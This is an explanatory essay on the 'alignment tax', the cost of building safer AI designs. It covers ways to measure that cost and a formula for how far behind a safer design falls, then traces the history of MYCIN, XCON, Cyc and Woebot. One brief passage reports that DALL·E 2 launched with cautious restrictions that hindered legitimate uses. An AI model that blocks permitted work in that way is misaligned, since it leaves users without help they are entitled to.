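# The fate of AI designs promoted as safer but less capable

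## The cost of safety and how it is measured

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have proposed designs whose appeal was that people could read them, check them or limit what they did. An expert system reasons from if-then rules written by specialists, so a doctor who doubts its advice can look up the rule behind it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Other proposals restrict a system's job, for example to answering questions, without changing how it works inside. These designs have usually had to compete with systems that were more powerful, or seemed so at the time. Today they compete with large neural networks, which learn from data. Engineers often call these networks black boxes because nobody can directly follow how they reach an output.

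Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for what a developer gives up by building an aligned or safer system instead of the best alternative it could build without that aim. The developer may spend more money, computation or staff time, release the system months later, or end up with a product that does its job less well.

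### Where the idea came from

Before the idea had its current name, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for a version of it in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do the full range of human intellectual work.) He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computers, one that takes every shortcut and one that hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the reckless project takes two, and at least twelve if the reckless project takes ten.

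Much of the case that safety is costly rests on analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Most of the cost of a rocket goes toward keeping it from exploding. Yudkowsky also listed delays specific to AI: the careful team might refuse to rent computers from a cloud provider that it does not trust with its code, and if people must approve every major action, the system can move only as fast as they do. The argument assumes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, making a system more intelligent does not by itself give it good goals. The analogies show that engineers spend heavily on very high reliability. They are much weaker evidence of how much money or time safety would add to an AI project, since a hundredfold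 cost per line is a far larger increase than a 50% delay.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the idea widely known in a talk at an effective altruism conference in August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use of the phrase and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". When he posted the talk as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that its main diagram applies the tax to alignment alone. The diagram puts making AI competent on a separate branch, so the extra money a hospital pays for a more accurate diagnostic program would not count as an alignment tax.

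Christiano named two ways to deal with the tax, which are to pay it or to reduce it. To pay it, companies and governments would have to be willing to bear the extra cost and to hold a system back until it is aligned. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* includes under this heading persuading individual developers to pay and helping groups of them coordinate so that they all do. The entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early alignment work appeared, describes two ways to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align, for example by improving a readable kind of model until it rivals a neural network. They can also make existing algorithms easier to align, for example by adding safety training to a neural network.

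The LessWrong entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and no system. The entry says the real tax is likely to fall between these extremes.

The tax can also be negative, because a safer method sometimes makes a system more useful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) prefers to call this an "alignment subsidy". The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* uses cars to illustrate how a negative tax might become positive over time. Early cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them usable at all. Once engineers had stopped cars from exploding, further safety measures began to make the ride worse, and seat belts were very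 unpopular when governments first required them. A negative tax on an early system is therefore weak evidence about the tax on a later, more capable one. This matters for the debate about InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI built from GPT-3.

### Putting a number on it

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation, and payment for the people who judge the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

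The usual way to measure a performance tax is to run the same tests before and after safety training and subtract. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes this as a formula:

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre stands for the model's internal settings before safety training, θ_safe for the settings after it, and Φ for the score on a fixed set of general tests. If a model scored 70 before and 67 after, the tax is 3 points. The method is cheap and repeatable, but there is no obvious way to convert points into dollars, which makes the results awkward to use in budgeting. It also needs a "before" model. An expert system has no earlier, unsafe version, so its tax has to be measured against a different kind of program, and the result will depend on which program is chosen.

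Leike proposed measuring the tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs, when answering, to match the unaligned model's performance. This comes closer to a measure of money. One way to use extra computation is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same question and a scoring method picks the best one to show the user. If an aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned one, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%.

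Leike's next example contains a small mistake. The model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks and a single answer on the rest, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%. But the tax is supposed to count only the *extra* computation, and the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. That leaves three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks, so the model writes an average of 1.3 answers per task and the tax is 30%. This matches the method in the best-of-2 example, where writing two answers counts as 100% extra.

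More fundamentally, the measure works only where extra computation can recover the lost performance. Best-of-n requires answers that vary and a scorer that can recognise a good one. A program that applies fixed rules gives the same answer every time, so running it four times does not improve the result. For such a design, the compute tax on some tasks is infinite, even if the program is excellent on others.

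Averages can also hide differences between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines Safety Cost as how often an unaligned model's answers beat the aligned model's answers to harmless requests, and finds that it falls mostly on speakers of languages other than English. The paper attributes much of this to training recipes that developers designed mainly around English, and so treats it as a side effect that better recipes could avoid. The word "tax" can therefore mislead by suggesting a fixed rate, because some of the loss that benchmarks record comes from poor safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the wider evidence, similarly favours measuring safety and usefulness together over assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

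Measuring them together also guards against favouring a method that has a tax of zero but prevents nothing. The *pop culture* essay raises this worry about the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A sceptic could say that this training provides no safety worth mentioning, in which case calling its tax low is a category error. The essay adds that developers learn the actual tax only in retrospect, and perhaps not even then. If a failure has a 1% chance of happening and doesn't happen, that doesn't show that the precaution against it was a waste.

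### Costs that stay put and costs that grow

A single percentage can't be used to predict how the cost of safety will change as systems become more powerful. In an invented example, an ordinary AI system costs $100 million to build, its successor costs $1 billion, and the one after that costs $10 billion. If safety is a one-time cost of $50 million, say for a method that then works forever, it equals 50 percent of the cost of the first system and 0.5 percent of the cost of the third. If safety always doubles the cost, the extra spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion to $10 billion, but stays at 100 percent of the ordinary cost. If the multiple itself rises with capability, from two to four to eight, the extra spending on the third system is $70 billion. A developer who had looked only at the first system could not have distinguished the constant multiple from the growing one, because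 both double that system's cost.

Development taxes seem to be more like a one-time cost. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. Delays can also shrink. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, but by the time of the post it could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect this to last, because once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need new methods, such as having AI help judge it.

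Growth is most dangerous for performance taxes, because they compound if each generation of models needs a new round of safety work and each round reduces performance more than the last. Growth is also a problem for designs that depend on people reading their rules. A person can check a hundred rules in an afternoon, but a hundred thousand interacting rules are much harder to check, even if each one is just as readable.

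### Competing on performance, cost and date

Whether a safety tax is too large depends on what the safer system is competing for. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date competitiveness. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can have it ready as soon as its rivals or not much later. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) instead distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether the process of producing the system can compete, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI for.

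Kokotajlo used three imagined futures to show why it matters whether a safer system is late, expensive or less capable. In the first, one AI system passes a threshold and then improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. The date decides almost everything, so a project that is 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In the second, AI systems spread through the economy over several decades, and no single group dominates. Being late hardly matters, but being expensive or mediocre matters a great deal. In the third, powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for most of a decade, and the side with the best strategic advice wins. The factions will pay almost anything for a better adviser, so performance matters and price does not.

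The same design can do well in one of these futures and badly in another. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularisation, which modifies an AI system so that it deliberately avoids having large effects on the world. Such a system might be worth using in a slowly changing economy, but it would make a poor adviser to a head of government, whose decisions need to have large effects. Kokotajlo called these judgments "mere hot takes", and they are too tentative to rely on as forecasts. A firmer conclusion is that calling a design "less capable" is incomplete without specifying the tasks and what it is being compared with.

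Companies in commercial markets can bear very little alignment tax. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to language models, because its customers can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 may be an example. It launched with cautious restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses, and two less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, attracted more users. Leike rightly noted that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

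*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it does little damage to general capabilities and fits easily into their existing training process. They may choose a method that lowers performance by 3% but requires only some extra data over one that lowers it by 1% but requires a new architecture.

A performance tax that would make a commercial chatbot uncompetitive can be tolerable outside the market. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research, which have to solve a problem but don't have to win customers. If the research needed for a new model took computation worth 1% of the model's development cost, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer could still afford. Leike concluded that, under favourable assumptions, a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for this work.

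### From extra computation to years behind

The cost of a safer design can often be restated as a delay, measured by how long it would take for the design to become affordable. AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a design that is too expensive this year may be affordable later.

Suppose the leading design reaches some level of capability today with a training run of a certain size, and the safer design needs T times as much computation to reach the same level. Suppose also that, for both designs, the computation needed to reach that level shrinks by a factor of g every year. After n years the safer design needs T/gⁿ of today's run. When that fraction has fallen to 1, the safer design can match today's leader on today's budget. Solving for n gives the lag:

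years behind = ln T / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available figure for g. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Its central estimate is that the training computation needed to reach a given point on the scale falls by a factor of about six a year. With g = 6, a twofold tax puts the safer design ln 2/ln 6, or about 0.4 years, behind. The delay grows with the logarithm of the tax, so a tenfold tax means about 1.3 years and a hundredfold tax about 2.6.

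Other estimates of g are quite different. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a famous 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that training efficiency improves by a factor of three a year. Ho's group also obtained a figure of about nine by tracking the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, whereas the central estimate tracks the most capable models.

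| Yearly efficiency growth (g) | Lag for a 2x tax | Lag for a 10x tax | Lag for a 100x tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 years | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 9 | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

Even the central estimate of six is uncertain, because it depends on how much extra computation improves capability, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Across the three, the possible values of g run from 1 to 50. A safer design that needs ten times as much computation would catch up in about seven months if g is 50, but never if g is 1, because efficiency would not improve. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the estimates from the Llama 3.1 family, which are the highest. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs,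 because they lacked the data to test this.

The formula also assumes a fixed computing budget, but leading developers have been using more computation every year. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a model with a tenth of the computation scores about 0.39 points lower, and the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year from better methods and bigger budgets together. A safer project whose budget grew as fast as the leaders' would therefore be about 0.7 years behind, roughly half of the 1.3 years in the table. A project with a flat budget would fall further and further behind.

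The most important assumption is that the safer design benefits from the same progress as its rival. This is reasonable for safety training added to an ordinary neural network, since anything that reduces the computation the network needs also helps the safer version, but much less so for a design that works on different principles. If a safer design needs twice the computation today and shares none of the sixfold yearly improvement, it needs 12 times as much as its rival after a year, 72 times after two and 432 times after three. With shared progress, it would match its rival's current efficiency in under five months, but without it, it never does. A small initial difference in computation is therefore a poor guide to a design's prospects unless one also knows whether the design can use improvements made to the dominant approach.

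The formula also leaves out some kinds of cost. T is a multiple of training computation, but Leike's best-of-2 example doubles the computation needed for each answer, for as long as anyone uses the system. Yudkowsky worried about delays such as waiting for people to inspect and approve things. These do not shrink as computation gets cheaper, and a project must add them to the lag that the formula gives. Even a lag of a few months can lose the race. A twofold tax at g = 6 amounts to about 140 days, and 100 days is enough to lose in the first of Kokotajlo's imagined futures.

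### What to ask of each design

Before calculating the cost of safety, a historian has to establish who called a design safer, and when. People today may describe an old program as a safe alternative because its rules are readable, when its builders promoted it as the most capable program available. In that case, we can learn something about readable programs from its decline, but very little about whether buyers will pay for safety. Similarly, a safety claim made before the design competed was a selling point that customers could accept or refuse, while one made after it lost may be a consolation.

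The report then compares each design with the best rival of the same period, noting whether it produced worse results or needed more computation, labour or time. The claim that a design was less capable needs checking, since some designs with a reputation for weakness matched their rivals on the task they were built for. Finally, the report records what happened to each design. It may have been abandoned, survived in a niche where mistakes have serious consequences, become compulsory by law, or become a component of the systems it was meant to replace.

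The best-remembered cases are a biased sample. A design with loud promoters, large grants and a public collapse is recorded in memoirs and cautionary tales. A safety measure that barely reduced capability tends to become ordinary practice, and after a few years nobody remembers that it was ever an alternative. Counting the famous failures would thus make safer designs look more likely to fail than they were. Published measurements of lost capability may be biased in the other direction, because many of them come from people who are proposing a method and want others to use it. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, reports that its technique has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. That may be correct, but a team that had found a large effect would have had less reason to write a paper recommending the technique.

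## Expert systems: knowledge written by hand as rules

Programmers build an expert system by interviewing specialists and writing the specialists' knowledge down as rules. A separate program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to each case. The best-documented example is MYCIN, which doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections.

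The Stanford group picked this problem because doctors were handling it badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes a study of a 500-bed community hospital in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged only 13% of antibiotic decisions to be rational and 66% to be clearly irrational. The decisions are also hard because a laboratory usually needs at least a day or two to identify the organism behind an infection. A very sick patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to choose drugs that will work against the most likely organisms.

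### Rules, certainty factors and goals

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version of MYCIN with 200 rules, and by 1978 the system had almost 500. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints one of the rules in full. Under this rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups) and its cells are round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one common cause of meningitis.

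The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The designers asked each specialist how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions were true. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN group's own retrospective, gives this approximation:

certainty factor ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

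Here P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that an organism is *Neisseria* and raises this to 84% after seeing the first laboratory report. The evidence has removed 64 of the 80 percentage points of doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.8.

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x). Two weak rules at 0.1 each therefore give 0.19, just short of the 0.2 threshold below which MYCIN treated a condition as unsupported and stopped asking about the rest of the rule. The designers admitted the threshold was arbitrary. They had added it mainly to spare doctors pointless questions.

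The specialists who supplied the certainty factors had mixed how probable a disease was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, so a doctor who read "0.8" on the screen could not tell how much of it came from each. The group later conceded that its attempt to justify the numbers from probability theory was flawed. However, the program's advice did not depend on the exact values, and specialists needed only four or five levels of strength.

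MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity. If one of those rules depended on the organism's category, finding the category became a new goal, and MYCIN looked up the rules for that. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, such as a laboratory result, it asked the doctor.

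### Part of a consultation

Scott and colleagues reproduce part of a MYCIN session about an organism from a patient's blood. After 14 questions, the program had established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed rule 37, the rule it was trying to use. The rule's first three conditions were the facts already established, and the fourth was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that was also true, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteria, a large family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* instead.

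Typing WHY a second time moved up one level and displayed rule 3, which used the organism's category to find its identity. The doctor could also move down by typing HOW to see the basis for a finding. For the finding that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN displayed rule 27, which had given that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the rival conclusion, that the organism grew only without oxygen, 0.2. For the finding that the organism was Gram-negative, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

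The programming behind these answers was simple. MYCIN recorded each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY by searching up this record and HOW by searching down it. Because the programmers built all the rules from about 60 standard elements, a small set of templates could turn any rule into English. The explanations were accurate in an important sense, since the rules on the screen were the ones that produced the advice.

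MYCIN's explanations were also limited. A doctor could learn which rule the program had used but not why the rule was true. Many rules compressed several steps of medical reasoning into one, and the program didn't contain the steps in between. The MYCIN group discovered how much was missing when it built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the same rules and found that they were not enough to teach students. The group also declined to publish the rules for doctors and students to read, because it thought they left out many causes and made little sense outside the program.

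### The blinded test of 1979

The group tested MYCIN three times. In one test, on blood infections, the judges knew which advice came from the computer, and they disagreed with one another about the right treatment. A later test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), corrected the first problem by hiding who had written each prescription.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital. They included at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case. Ten "prescribers" recommended drugs for each patient before anyone had identified the organism: MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor still in training), a medical student, and the doctors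 who had treated the patient. All but the treating doctors worked from the same written summaries. The people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked.

Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on meningitis rated the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a specialist considered it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative. With eight specialists and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

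| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most specialists accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
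| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. It also used relatively few drugs. Like MYCIN, the treating doctors never missed an organism, but they tended to prescribe several broad antibiotics at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

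In the three cases where MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of the specialists, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many of them wanted something more. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four specialists also chose penicillin, and the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

The study supports the conclusion that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's own specialists at this task, when someone else had already collected the facts and written them down. It does not show that MYCIN was better. MYCIN beat the top faculty member by two ratings out of 80, on only ten patients. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, which is unsurprising because one of them was a student. Within this narrow field, using readable rules did not measurably reduce MYCIN's performance.

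### Why no hospital used it

By the time these results appeared in print, the group had stopped developing MYCIN. From late 1978 it kept the program running only for demonstrations and student projects. The group had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* lists several reasons doctors did not use MYCIN, and poor advice is not among them. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log in and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The research computer that ran MYCIN was often busy, so a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour. A doctor could telephone a colleague in much less time, and most doctors were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics.

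MYCIN also needed an expensive type of computer that hospital wards did not have, and the group did not want to rewrite it for a cheaper one. Two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford. Medical funders wanted a finished product, while other funders wanted computer science. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computer science side still had money. The researchers had become more interested in building new programs that fixed MYCIN's technical weaknesses than in installing MYCIN.

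MYCIN's readability contributed to some of the obstacles it faced. Backward chaining made its explanations easy to produce and follow, but it also meant that the program set the order of questions, so a doctor who knew the crucial fact could not enter it until prompted. The group had chosen this arrangement partly because it could not get a computer to understand a patient description written in ordinary language. Other obstacles, such as the slow shared computer, would have affected any large program of the period.

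MYCIN's main problem seems to have been that it fitted poorly into a doctor's day, judging by the group's next medical program, ONCOCIN. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy and also used hand-written rules, but its designers first studied how information moved through the clinic, then made the program replace a form that doctors already had to fill in. A session took five to seven minutes, and doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using the program on a limited basis in May 1981.

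MYCIN's knowledge also went out of date. In the five years after work on it stopped, manufacturers introduced a new generation of antibiotics that changed the treatment of several common infections. A hospital that adopted MYCIN in 1978 would have had to keep paying specialists to revise the rules, or accept advice that grew worse over time.

### What doctors said they wanted

The MYCIN group had always assumed that doctors would reject a program that could not explain itself. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) tested this assumption in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* by surveying 146 physicians. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's later account, refers to a survey of 200. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were doctors at or near Stanford who had not.

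The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for an advice-giving program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, followed by its availability at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment, at −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis, at −0.45, ranked near the bottom.

The doctors in the survey were asked whether a program had to be perfect, and they reasonably said no, since they know that their colleagues make mistakes. Their answer does not prove that they care more about explanations than about accuracy. They might have answered differently if they had had to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was right 10% more often. The sample also leaned heavily towards people interested in computers, and all of them were describing programs they had mostly never used.

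Explanations may have been necessary for doctors to accept a program like MYCIN, but they were not sufficient. MYCIN met the top requirement, explaining its advice, but still went unused because it fell short on the second, being available wherever the doctor was.

### XCON and the price of upkeep

One expert system succeeded on a large scale in industry. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major computer manufacturer, let customers assemble their own systems from a long list of parts. Some orders lacked essential parts, and others included incompatible ones. Technical staff had to check every order by hand, and DEC's attempts to automate this with ordinary software had failed.

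John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University solved the problem with a program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. McDermott (1981) explains in *R1* that the program took a customer's order, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components should fit together. DEC's factories began using it regularly in January 1980. According to the summary *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98% and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, though another account gives DEC's own figure as about $40 million.

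DEC used XCON because it wanted correct orders and XCON was the most capable program available for the job, not a safer or weaker alternative. XCON's rules were readable, but that was not why DEC wanted them.

R1 later proved laborious to maintain. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee, puts the first version at about 750 rules. The engineers who inherited it did not know the programming language, and needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. DEC eventually trained people for such work with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

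By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. The program still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

Part of this cost came from changes in DEC's products. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40% to 50% of the knowledge about them changed each year, and any program that configured them would have had to keep up. But the rules made keeping up harder than expected. In principle an engineer could add or remove one rule without touching the others, but in a large collection a new rule could interfere with old ones, and someone had to notice when it did. The MYCIN group had met the same problem in a collection a tenth of the size.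 The best solution it found was to appoint one person, a "czar", to keep the rules consistent.

XCON did its job at least as well as anything else available, but as it became more successful, keeping it that good took more skilled labour, which performance tests would never have revealed.

### Cyc, and when safety became the selling point

MYCIN had detailed knowledge of infections but almost no other knowledge. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once entered that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb. MYCIN accepted this, even though it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant.

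In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers the common sense that would catch such mistakes. Over four decades, its staff accumulated tens of millions of assertions in formal logic, recording things that nobody bothers to put in an encyclopedia, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they are dead. Lenat's original argument for the project was about capability. Expert systems were brittle, failing abruptly on cases their rules did not cover, and a program with common sense would have something to fall back on. Lenat also hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn much of the rest by reading.

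By 2023 the argument had changed. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI system should have, beginning with explaining its answers. They argued that a language model can produce fluent falsehoods and cannot reliably show where an answer came from, whereas Cyc can show each step of an argument and the source of each premise. They recommended combining language models with Cyc rather than replacing them.

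The criticism of language models was fair, particularly in 2023, but it was weaker as an argument for Cyc because it relied more on worked examples than on measured comparisons. An explanation from Cyc shows that a conclusion follows from its assertions, but people still have to check that tens of millions of assertions are true and sufficient for the question. Lenat was also recommending a project he had worked on for most of his career, after language models had overtaken it in public attention and commercial use.

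The change in Cyc's case fits the wider history. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging command that showed programmers the rule in use. Someone at a weekly meeting pointed out that the same display, in English, would help doctors. The paper gives five reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Safety is not among them. The closest point is that doctors are morally and legally responsible for their decisions, so they need to understand any advice they follow.

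MYCIN's designers insisted early on that the program must not be a black box, but they treated this chiefly as a condition for getting doctors to use it. They argued that MYCIN would protect patients because its prescriptions would be better. Readable rules became a safety argument in their own right mainly after the leading systems had stopped being readable, so the decline of expert systems did not test the demand for safety.

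### Two explanations of the decline

The best-known explanation of why hand-written knowledge lost is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in what experts know helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off, and the added complexity can get in the way of methods that scale. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where large-scale search or learning eventually overtook systems that researchers had designed around their own understanding of the problem.

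Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered a different account in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out many of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks became dominant only in the 2010s, after researchers found that graphics chips designed for video games were very good at the arithmetic these networks require. Earlier, the popular programming languages for AI had been LISP and Prolog, which suited logic and rules. Once an idea has won, it attracts money and tools, and the alternatives become more expensive to try.

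MYCIN fits Hooker's account better than Sutton's. In 1978, no method that used more computation had beaten it. Its advice was as good as a specialist's, but it ran only on computers that hospitals didn't have. By the time the group published its retrospective, smaller and cheaper machines could run MYCIN's programming language, but it was too late because the program's medical knowledge was already out of date.

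XCON's trouble is much harder to explain as bad luck with hardware. DEC made the computers used for much of the AI research of the 1970s, and it had the money and the motive to make XCON succeed. XCON struggled because every improvement depended on someone who understood the rules, which is close to Sutton's point. In the lag formula, hand-written rules get very little of the yearly efficiency gain that learned systems get, because a faster computer runs XCON's 6,200 rules more quickly but people still have to write any new ones.

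Hooker's and Sutton's accounts compete most directly over Cyc. Following Hooker, a supporter could say that Cyc received a tiny fraction of the money later spent on neural networks, and that nobody knows what a comparable investment would have produced. That is true, but in forty years Cyc never became able to do most of the work of extending itself. Language models acquired much of the same everyday knowledge from text that people had written for other reasons. On balance, Sutton's explanation seems stronger for systems that try to cover a large and changing part of the world, while Hooker's helps explain why narrow programs that already worked did not spread.

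Neither explanation implies that a small set of written rules is a bad idea. Sutton was describing what happens over decades as computation grows. A hospital that needs a rule for one decision, and can wait a year between revisions, does not face XCON's problem. Doctors still use scores they can add up by hand.

### Woebot, a scripted program among language models

Woebot was a more recent product whose replies were written in advance. Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched the chatbot in 2017 to guide users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression and anxiety. The software used machine learning to classify what users typed, but the company's writers scripted the replies with clinical experts.

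Unlike the makers of MYCIN and XCON, Woebot's makers presented this design as the safer one, and did so while the product was competing. Woebot could send only sentences that a person had approved, whereas a language model writes each reply from scratch and may produce something harmful that nobody anticipated.

The guarantee was real but limited, because an approved sentence can still be the wrong reply. In 2018 the BBC sent Woebot a test message in which a 12-year-old disclosed sexual abuse. Woebot failed to recognise the emergency and praised the user for caring about connection. Because the replies were scripted, the company could find and fix that fault. But its writers had to foresee each kind of message or learn about it from a failure, just as DEC's engineers had to supply each new rule.

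Woebot shut down its app on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose authorisation the company needed to market Woebot as a treatment. Darcy also said the company wanted to use large language models, but the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate them.

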